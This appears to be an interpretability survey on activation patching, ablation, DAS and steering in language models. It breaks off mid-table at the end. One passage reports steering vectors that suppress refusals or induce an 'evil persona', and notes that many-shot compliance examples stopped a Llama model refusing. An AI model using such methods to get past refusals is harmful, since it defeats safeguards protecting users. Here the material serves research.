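Li and Janson defend optimal ablation on the grounds that a constant can't give the model any information about the particular input. But it can still give the model information about the task. Suppose a component passes on the answer to a yes-or-no question, and 90% of the answers are yes. A constant that means "yes" would leave 90% of the outputs unchanged, so the component would seem to matter little even though every answer depended on it. Patching in the component's value from a question with the opposite answer would change every output.

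The indirect-object task is less of a concern because the names differ between sentences, so no constant could supply the right one. But the constants could still give later layers the information that a name should come next, and the circuit being tested would not have to compute that itself. An optimised constant might also work by activating a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate.

The opposite error is possible too. Suppose components $a$ and $b$ are always equal, both −1 or both 1 with equal probability, and the output is $10(a-b)^2$. The ordinary output is always 0. If the evaluator replaces $a$ with a constant $c$, the average output becomes

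$$\tfrac12\cdot10(c-1)^2+\tfrac12\cdot10(c+1)^2=10(c^2+1)$$

This is at least 10 for any constant. Yet $a$ contains no information that $b$ lacks, so the whole effect comes from the mismatch. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing completely. In this example, counterfactual ablation would measure no effect if the altered prompt left $b$ unchanged, because $a$ would then stay the same too.

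Counterfactual ablation requires a prompt that differs from the original only in the information under study. Such prompts are fairly easy to write when the task is a template with two names. For ordinary reviews and social media posts, Nur'aini and colleagues consider them laborious to write and often ambiguous. They instead used averages as replacement values, computed from equal numbers of texts with each sentiment to avoid favoring one answer.

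## Whether an edited run uses the model's normal computation

An edit can produce exactly the output that the evaluator predicted by a route the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues give a small example. Suppose a model computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

and $h_1$ equals $h_2$ on every ordinary input, so the first two terms cancel. One input gives the activations $(1,1,1,1)$ and an output of 1. Another gives $(3,3,-1,-1)$ and an output of −1. If a researcher patches $h_2$ alone from the second input into the first, the activations become $(1,3,1,1)$ and the output becomes −1, just as if the whole input had changed. The researcher would probably conclude that $h_2$ is how the model tells the two inputs apart, but on ordinary inputs the output depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$.

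Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. Most of the dispute is about how often something similar happens and what researchers can still conclude when it does.

### Why patching leaves the natural region

The patched activations $(1,3,1,1)$ never occur naturally, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates nearly always creates some activations that never occur naturally. In their disc example, combining the coordinates of two natural activations gave a point outside the disc.

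Patching can leave any convex region of natural activations (one with no dents or holes) except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, so the disc is only one example. If patching never left the region, a researcher could start from any natural activation, replace its coordinates one at a time with values they take on other inputs, and always get a natural result. The region would then contain every combination of those values, and a convex region that does so must be a box. In a box, the range of one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. An evaluator needs the same independence to splice two people's records without creating an impossible one, such as a record of a pregnant man.

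The proof guarantees that some patches leave the region, but not that most do or that they go far. Grant and colleagues therefore measured three common kinds of edit in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, and the edit puts this imperfect copy in place of the original.
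- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of an activation to patch.

In all three cases, the edited activations differed from the natural ones they were meant to imitate by more than natural activations differ from each other. Grant and colleagues call these differences divergences. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because some divergences are harmless.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

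A divergence is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on the later layers. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a table of weights $W$, and $v$ is a change for which $Wv=0$, then

$$W(h+v)=Wh$$

An edit can produce an activation unlike any in training without changing the layer's output. Similarly, if later layers respond only to the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 7 can create a combination of values that never otherwise occurs and still not affect the output.

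Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after the edit. Their example has three units that take four numbers as input:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1&=\max(0,\;0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\
u_2&=\max(0,\;h_2-0.5)\\
u_3&=\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units sum to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, and adding it to the class-B activations should make the network classify them as A.

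| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit works in both cases. For $(0,0,1,0)$, the whole effect comes from $u_3$, which is zero on every natural activation. For $(0,0,1,1)$, it comes from $u_1$, which is also active for real members of class A. The edit therefore depends on the hidden pathway only in the first case, although Grant and colleagues say that it succeeds only by activating that pathway.

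They also move the edited activation to the nearest average of class-A activations. The effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused it. But the nearest average is $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$ in both cases, including the one that uses $u_1$. That point is also unnatural, and the network assigns it to class B although it lies halfway between two members of class A. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the hidden pathway from the normal one here.

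An edit can also look harmless in every context a researcher tests and still change the output in others. Grant and colleagues add a class C to the example, along with a number that depends on the context. After the edit to $(0,0,1,0)$, the network switches to class C once this number exceeds 0.75, whereas without the edit it would have to exceed 1.25. A researcher who only tried contexts below 0.75 would see nothing wrong, and trying every context is infeasible.

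How much this matters depends on the claim. Which unit is responsible matters if a researcher claims that adding the vector $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$ shows how the network normally recognises class A, but not if they claim only that it makes the network answer "A". Even a change with $Wv=0$ can mislead a researcher who studies the individual weights in $W$, because the separate products change although their sum doesn't. Grant and colleagues conclude that no list of harmless divergences could hold for every claim. They propose a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, but it doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

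### A dormant unit that carries the effect

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of whole units, because a model may spread one piece of information over many units. If $h$ is the activation on the current input, $h'$ is the activation on another input, and $d$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$\hat h=h+\big[d\cdot(h'-h)\big]\,d$$

This patch changes $h$ to match $h'$ along $d$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ unchanged. DAS keeps the model fixed and trains $d$ until patching produces the outputs that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

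Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a direction can pass this test without being one the model uses. They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input. Given a number $x$, it computes three hidden values, $(x,0,x)$, and then the output

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

The value $h_1$ changes with the input but does not affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call $h_2$ dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only $h_3$ passes the input to the output. The table shows the results of running the network on $x=1$ and patching in values from $x=5$.

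| What the researcher patches | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three values | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone doesn't change the output, but patching along the diagonal between them produces exactly the other input's output. The two inputs differ by 4 in $h_1$, and the patch spreads this difference along the diagonal, adding 2 to $h_1$ and 2 to $h_2$. The change in $h_1$ has no effect, while the change in $h_2$ is multiplied by its weight of 2 and raises the output by 4. The output changes even though $h_3$, which normally determines it, keeps its old value of 1.

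### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. To choose the right name, the model uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce this information, and heads in later layers use it. The MLP block in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads, but an earlier study found that it contributes little to the task.

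DAS nevertheless found a direction in that block that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching it from a sentence with the names swapped reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 46.7%. The block computes 3,072 values and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire block increased the right name's lead by 8%.

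Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. By patching one direction in an MLP block, they made the model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole block. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one layer's weights, works even on layers that don't seem to store the fact. They show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to changing activations along one direction, so it too could work through a dormant pathway.

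Another possible explanation is that the block contains two directions that both carry the order of the names but cancel out, as $h_1$ and $h_2$ do in the opening example, and patching one of them breaks the balance. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this out but consider it less likely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. A random block hasn't learned anything about names, so this suggests that the search will find a direction whatever the block does. They also expect such directions in every MLP block between two components that exchange information, and it would be surprising if all those blocks took part in the exchange.

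### The reply: sound directions fail the test too

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed DAS. Their main objection is to the test in which a researcher removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the effect shrinks. They apply it to $h_3$ in the copying network, which everyone agrees is a sound explanation. The direction for $h_3$ splits into two perpendicular parts:

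$$(0,0,1)=(0,-0.4,0.8)+(0,0.4,0.2)$$

The part $(0,-0.4,0.8)$ has no effect on the output, because $2\times(-0.4)+0.8=0$. When Wu and colleagues patch along the remaining part, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, compared with 5 for the full direction. This increase is 20% of the full direction's, so $h_3$ would count as an illusion under the test.

Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the 20% depends on using the shortened direction. Patching normally uses directions of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code restores this length. They expect restoring it to make $h_3$ look even worse, but it removes the problem. The hidden values become $(1,1.6,1.8)$ and the output is 5 again.

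Restoring the length doesn't fix the test, because the diagonal direction then passes too. The copying network has a single output, so only movement along $(0,2,1)$ affects it, and whatever remains of either direction lies along that line. If the length isn't restored, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$. Neither version of the test identifies the sound direction in this network, so the general objection holds, although part of the calculation is wrong.

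Wu and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Ordinary inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason to expect this variation to exclude directions that have no effect on later layers. A good direction can therefore have a large disconnected part. They agree that cases like the MLP block will be common, but see them as facts about how networks represent information.

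Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The GPT-2 direction made the model switch to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although the unedited model was right 91.6% of the time. They would call that a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction in the right name's lead over the wrong name can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead has halved but the model's answer is the same.

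This can happen, but it doesn't describe GPT-2 very well. The unedited model favored the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, so nearly halving the lead in raw scores is a substantial change. Several components also contribute to the answer. The criticism is stronger for the experiment on facts, because the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Each direction may therefore only produce one particular answer. For the name task, they tested on new names and sentence templates.

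Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got almost the same accuracy, about 4% for the MLP block. They conclude that the block contains hardly any information about the order of the names. So the two groups agree that GPT-2 doesn't use this block to keep track of the names, but they disagree about what to call the direction that DAS found there.

### Parts that outdo the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, look for a reference that doesn't depend on splitting directions into parts. They start from the odd published finding that patching a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effect, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole activation.

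The explanation is mostly geometry. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two inputs' activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, which treats the output as a straight-line function of the activation, the effects are

$$\text{whole activation: } w\cdot\Delta \qquad\qquad \text{one direction } d\text{: } (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

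The separate effects of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

In a two-dimensional example, the input changes only the first coordinate, so $\Delta=(1,0)$, while the output depends on both, with $w=(1,1)$. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole activation because patching along it moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the input doesn't change that coordinate. With $w=(0,1)$, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. The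 dormant unit produces its effect in the same way.

If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, and is less than 90°, the best direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In the copying network, the angle is about 72° and the factor is about 2.1. If the researcher chose the direction with the largest effect and patched from an input of 5, the network would output 9.3.

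### What the training objective rewards

Whether editing a learned direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation depends on the training loss. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the predicted answer, so it favors directions with larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with squared error, which penalizes moving the output too little or too far.

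The comparison covered 90 tasks and 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Patching the whole of the last activation before the output must have exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, because nothing else feeds into the output. When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded this total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3.0 depending on the model. When trained with a squared error that targeted the total effect, directions that started from the same random values had effects within about 3% of it. Only the training objective had changed, so this is strong evidence that it causes most of the excess.

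DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases when new pairs of subject–verb agreement sentences changed only the noun's number. The original pairs also changed the noun itself, which could have pushed the output back and made the total effect look weak.

In six smaller models, patching with DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no detectable positive effect, either alone or combined with patching another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

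Patching the whole activation and patching the learned direction sometimes gave very different results. For one word in a movie review, patching the whole activation produced 9% of the total effect, while patching the learned direction produced 86%. Nearly all of this difference disappeared when the researchers held the later layers' attention fixed, so that the patch couldn't change how much weight the model gave to each word. The learned direction had worked mainly by increasing attention to a word that the unedited model gave little weight.

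Using the squared error with the total effect as the target didn't fix this, because most locations naturally contribute only part of the total effect. When the target was the effect of the whole activation at the same location, the result was close to the target.

### Whole-state patching as the reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of patching the whole activation at the same location. The whole-activation patch requires no training and transfers everything the model computed there. If the learned effect is larger, they advise against treating the excess as stronger evidence about the location. If the whole-activation patch has no effect, they advise against concluding that the model uses the location at all.

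Comparing the effect of editing a direction with that of editing the whole activation reveals a problem with the GPT-2 direction, which reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7% while the whole MLP block increased it. But the comparison only measures the size of an effect, and an edit can produce the expected effect through a computation the model doesn't normally use. In the copying network, for example, the comparison doesn't reveal the problem with the diagonal direction, because editing that direction and editing the whole activation both give exactly 5.

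A direction can be a good explanation of the model's behavior even when editing it has a larger effect than editing the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues found a second direction for the order of the names in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Editing this direction reduced the right name's lead by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation, and they have good evidence that the model uses the direction.

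Patching the whole activation at one word isn't a perfect standard either, because it mixes two runs: the rest of the sentence keeps its original activations. In one model, patching two words moved the output about 20% further than replacing the entire input did. The comparison could also miss a location that matters only in combination with several others.

Sampling error can also produce an apparent excess over 100%. An earlier study reported that a learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8% at a site where a full patch must score exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on the same model and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the result isn't reliably above 100%.

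### Pathway rerouting in image tests

Searching for the largest effect causes a similar problem in tests of heatmaps. Picard and colleagues suggested that a classifier might recognise a partly restored picture using internal steps that it doesn't use on the complete picture. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting and test for it in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*.

The researchers built a method, EQO, that searches directly for the pixel ranking with the highest score on the insertion test. They then identified the channels (internal feature maps) that mattered most to the classifier's prediction on the original photo. Starting with the last block of features, they zeroed one channel at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the predicted class's probability most, until that probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those channels zeroed throughout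 and calculated how much of the score remained. The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet photos and two classifiers. ClipGrad is the researchers' remedy.

| Ranking method | VGG16: insertion score | VGG16: share surviving | ResNet-50: insertion score | ResNet-50: share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 39% | 0.563 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.431 | 36% | 0.480 | 38% |
| EQO | 0.729 | 79% | 0.849 | 82% |
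| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 36% | 0.590 | 42% |

EQO had by far the best insertion scores, and it kept about four-fifths of each score when the channels behind the original prediction were zeroed. The other methods kept 36 to 46%. Zeroing the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the losses came specifically from removing the channels behind the original prediction.

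The surviving share doesn't by itself prove rerouting. The search stops when the probability has halved, so the remaining channels may also contribute to the ordinary prediction. EQO also pushes the classifier towards very high confidence, and a prediction with a large lead can still rank first after losing several channels.

A test with all-black images gives stronger evidence. Starting from these images, EQO could make the classifiers predict a requested class in 93 to 100% of attempts. The images contained no evidence for any class, so it must have come from the pattern of the edit. ClipGrad, which discards any search step that would move an internal value further from its value on the original image, reduced the rate to 0.1%.

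The two tests sometimes give conflicting results. A looser version of ClipGrad had a normal surviving share on VGG16 (42%) but still produced the requested class from 95% of black images. On a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan masked squares of the image instead of channels, EQO's surviving share was no higher than that of two ordinary methods. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that zeroing channels can create unnatural internal states, which is the usual problem with zero ablation. Replacing the channels with their averages instead sometimes raised the score above its original level.

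These results show that a high insertion score doesn't prove that a heatmap identifies the evidence the classifier used, especially if someone designed the heatmap to score well. They aren't evidence that ordinary heatmaps score well by rerouting, since most of those heatmaps' insertion score disappeared along with the original channels.

### What a successful patch establishes

A successful patch shows that changing the patched part of the activation is enough to cause the observed change in output. None of these critics denies this, and for some purposes it is sufficient. For example, an engineer who wants to correct a fact in a model can use an edit that works through a dormant pathway, provided the edit also works in other contexts.

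Training an edit to remove a harmful behavior may not be enough for safety. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest that the edit could suppress the behavior through a computation the model doesn't normally use, and leave the computation that originally produced it in place. They haven't tested this.

To claim that the model normally sends information through a location, a researcher needs at least to know what happens when the whole activation there changes. Larger patches are less likely to activate a hidden pathway, but they are also less informative. Patching every position in a layer makes the rest of the run identical to a run on the other input, so it can't activate a hidden pathway. But it would produce the other input's output whatever that layer does, so the result doesn't show where in the layer the information is. Smaller patches can show this, but only by mixing activations from two runs, which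 can activate a hidden pathway.

A claim about a particular direction needs evidence other than the patching result. For the direction in the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues traced the signal to the attention heads that an earlier study had identified. They also calculated, without DAS, which direction most affects how later heads choose between the names. Its cosine similarity to the one DAS learned was 0.78, where 1 means identical and two random directions would typically score about 0.03. When they removed the part of the learned direction that those later heads don't use, the patch still reduced the right name's lead by 127.5%.

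## Keeping edited activations close to natural ones

A hidden pathway stays inactive as long as later layers receive the kind of activations they normally process. This gives researchers a reason to want every edited activation to land where the model's own activations lie. Resample ablation partly meets this standard, because the model produced each replacement value on another input. Steering, another common edit, has no such safeguard. It adds a vector $v$ to an activation $h$:

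$$\hat h=h+\alpha v$$

Researchers usually take $v$ to be the difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and a large enough value pushes any activation out of the natural region.

Strong steering tends to damage the output. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two language models questions with pairs of matched answers, one showing a target trait and the other its opposite. As steering strength increased, the odds of the trait answer over its opposite rose and then levelled off. The total probability of the two answers was highest near zero strength and fell as steering strengthened. Xu and colleagues attribute this fall to activations leaving the natural region, but they assume this and don't measure the activations' distance from that region.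 The total could also fall because the model switches to other sensible answers.

### Four measures of distance

Suppose natural activations have two independent coordinates. The first has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares two edits that each move the activation $(100,0)$ by 1.

| Measure | Edit to (101, 0) | Edit to (100, 1) |
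|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | 1.01 | 1.00005 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.99995 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the average | 0.1 | 10 |
| Earth Mover's Distance, if every activation moves the same way | 1 | 1 |

The norm ratio is the length of the edited activation divided by the length of the original. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. Both measures make the second edit look negligible because the first coordinate is much larger than the second.

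Mahalanobis distance compares a change with how much natural activations vary in that direction. If $\mu$ is their average and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, it is

$$\sqrt{(\hat h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\hat h-\mu)}$$

This correctly puts the second edit ten standard deviations from the average. But the measure fails if natural activations form a ring. The center of the ring is their average, so its distance is zero even though no natural activation lies there.

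Earth Mover's Distance compares two sets of activations. If each set is a pile of earth, it is the smallest average distance one has to move the earth to turn one pile into the other:

$$\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-\hat h_j\rVert$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of earth that goes from natural activation $h_i$ to edited activation $\hat h_j$. As a baseline, Grant and colleagues also compute the distance between two sets of natural activations. They add several measures based on nearby natural activations, such as an activation's distance to the flat surface that best fits its nearest neighbors. A measure of that kind would detect an edited activation that lands in the center of a ring of natural ones.

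### Two positions with equal drift

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used the norm ratio and cosine similarity to defend a patching result. They gave the language model Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and prompted it to rate its confidence in each answer. They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, or has already computed it by the line break after the answer.

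The researchers first hid the answer by replacing the input values of its words with averages from other questions. The stated confidence fell to the lowest of ten levels. They then restored the original activation at one position in layer 25 while keeping the answer hidden.

| Restored position | Cosine similarity | Norm ratio | Confidence recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break after the answer | 0.999 | 0.94 | 24.3% |
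| Next token | 0.999 | 0.98 | −1.4% |

The similarities compare activations when the answer is hidden with activations when it is visible. The activations had drifted about equally at the line break and the next token, and by no more than activations for different questions normally differ. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that general disruption can't explain the recovery at the line break. This is fair, since the same amount of drift had no such effect one token later. But the later layers may not use the next token for confidence, in which case even a very unnatural value there would have no effect. The comparison therefore can't rule out an unusual pathway that starts at the line break.

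The cosine is also a poor guide here. Hiding the answer lowered the model's confidence from high to the lowest level, yet the cosine at the line break was still 0.999. Nearly all activations for different questions are this similar, so most of each activation must be the same for every question, and the information about confidence must be in the small remainder. The model also produced the restored value on that same question, so only the value's combination with a hidden answer is unnatural, and a measure of one position can't detect that.

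A separate experiment swapped line-break activations between questions. The stated confidence on a high-confidence question clearly fell only when the new activation came from a low-confidence question, not when it came from another high-confidence one. Both kinds of swap put a natural activation in the context of a different question, so this is better evidence that the activation carries information about confidence.

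Kumaran and colleagues also steered the model towards higher or lower confidence, and they describe the edited activations as within the natural range. At their stronger setting, the norm ratios were within that range, but the cosines fell below it. The cosines were 0.992 to 0.995, while 95% of natural pairs scored at least 0.997 or 0.998, depending on the position. Weaker steering stayed within the range and also changed the stated confidence, so the main finding still holds.

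### Activations that no prompt produces

An activation could pass all these checks even if no text would ever produce it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, for almost all steered activations, no such text exists.

A model has finitely many possible prompts, because its vocabulary and maximum input length are finite. Their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so a steered activation matches a natural one only if it lands exactly on one of these points. For a given pair of prompts and model parameters $\theta$, let $g(\theta)$ be the squared distance between the steered activation for the first prompt and the natural activation for the second, which is zero only when the two match. Under the assumptions made by Mishra and colleagues, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such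 a function is either zero everywhere or zero on a set with no volume. They find parameters for which $g$ isn't zero, so a randomly initialized model has probability zero of producing a match.

The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The network uses smooth functions such as GELU or tanh.
- Its initial parameters come from a continuous distribution, and training takes finitely many gradient steps.
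- The steering vector is random, or is a difference of averages with at least two prompts in each group. With one prompt in each group, adding the vector to one prompt's activation could simply reproduce the other's.
- The computation uses exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

Someone could also choose a vector to force a match at one word position, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

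The researchers tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using one vector that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an evil persona. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches the target, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token for every steered activation. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. So the nearest natural activations the search found came from a prompt that produces different behavior.

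The theorem is less damaging to steering than it sounds. The same proof covers a random vector a billion times smaller than any that researchers use, so proving that no prompt can reach an activation doesn't show whether the distortion is serious or trivial. It would be more useful to know whether some prompt comes close, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. The theorem is also about activations rather than behavior, and a prompt can produce similar behavior through different activations. When the researchers put 32 or 64 examples of compliance before a request, the smallest Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than without the examples.

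### Curved and straight paths

Steering with a single vector moves activations in a straight line, although natural activations may lie on a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight and curved paths. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop in calendar order, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them.

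If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the center, where no weekday's activations lie.

The researchers replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path and recorded the probability of every day. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between nonadjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words together sometimes had a higher probability than any single day.

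Wurgaft and colleagues scored a path by fitting a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and adding up how far the edited outputs strayed from it. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a path through ordinary outputs and then checking how closely those activations followed the first curve.

| Task | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | Match to curve ($R^2$), path found from outputs | Match to curve ($R^2$), straight path |
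|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the curved paths strayed 2.8 times less than the straight ones. Part of this advantage is expected, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. But the straight paths show that a half-strength edit doesn't always produce a result halfway between its endpoints. If an evaluator gradually increases a steering vector and sees a sudden change, the cause may be a gap between natural activations rather than a threshold in the model's reasoning.

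The reverse test is weaker evidence that natural outputs require natural activations, because the search covered only 32 dimensions, all from the space where the researchers had fitted the curve. A wider search might have found other activations that give the same outputs, just as Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 that worked through a dormant pathway.

### The Counterfactual Latent loss

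Being near some natural activation isn't enough. An edit that should turn Monday into Thursday fails if it lands on a perfectly natural Tuesday. The Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss therefore compares each edited activation with natural ones that have the intended meaning. Grant and colleagues added it to DAS, the method that learns which part of an activation to patch:

1. State which variables the activation should contain, and what values they should have after the patch. For example, the first might keep its value of −1 while the second changes from 3 to 1.
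2. Collect natural activations from inputs that have exactly those values, and average them to get a target, $h_{CL}$.
3. Apply the patch to get $\hat h$.
4. Compute the loss, which is small when the two are close and point the same way:

$$L_{CL}=\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{CL}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL})$$

5. Multiply it by a chosen weight, add the usual DAS loss, and adjust the learned part of the activation to reduce the total.

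In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving the CL loss a small weight reduced the Earth Mover's Distance, and the patches still produced the predicted outputs about as often as before.

A second experiment used artificial activations with two informative coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise, which a small network sorted into ten classes. Grant and colleagues trained one set of patches with the DAS loss alone and another with a CL loss that covered only the learned informative directions. The Earth Mover's Distance along the two informative coordinates was 0.032 with the DAS loss and 0.007 with the CL loss. Both sets of patches produced the predicted class more than 99% of the time, even though the tests included two classes left out of training, so the closer match to natural activations made almost no difference to how often the patches worked in this experiment.

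The benefit appeared in a harder test, in which the training and test classes didn't overlap. The researchers trained patches on a tightly spaced group of classes and tested them on a widely spaced group, and vice versa. Patches trained with the CL loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. However, those runs used three combinations of losses, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between them.

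The CL loss also requires natural inputs with the intended combination of values. If two features are always equal in natural inputs, none of those inputs can provide a target for an edit that changes only one feature. The target is also an average, which may itself be unnatural. In Grant and colleagues' hidden-pathway example, the network assigns the average of the two class-A activations to class B, so the CL loss would pull edits meant to produce class A towards a point the network assigns to class B.

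### Near edits with large effects

An edited activation's distance from natural ones doesn't determine whether the divergence is harmless or pernicious. Suppose one coordinate, $h$, naturally ranges from −1 to 1, and a later unit outputs $100\max(0,h-1)$. Raising $h$ from 1 to 1.05 adds 5 to the output through a unit that is inactive on every natural input. If later layers ignore another coordinate, moving it by 50 has no effect on the output.

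Some checks therefore combine distance with effect. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched activations with a large Mahalanobis distance. It classifies a distant patch as harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. But a researcher would also expect a large effect from correctly patching an important component, so this rule could reject good evidence. Nadaf doesn't report how often the check is right.

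Grant and colleagues propose a more targeted test that isolates the part of the edited activation lying outside the nearby natural region, adds only that part to many natural activations, and checks whether the output ever changes. This separates the edit's side effect from its intended effect. The test could still miss a side effect that appears only in an untested context or in combination with the rest of the edit.

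### Mechanisms that agree on every state visited

Keeping edits natural also limits what an experiment can reveal. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) study this problem in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* for two components, A and B, where A's output feeds into B. Suppose their activations are $a$ and $b$, both 0 on the original input, and B normally computes $b=a$. The table compares two possible rules for the model's output.

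| Edit | $(a,b)$ | $a+b$ | $a+b+a(b-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
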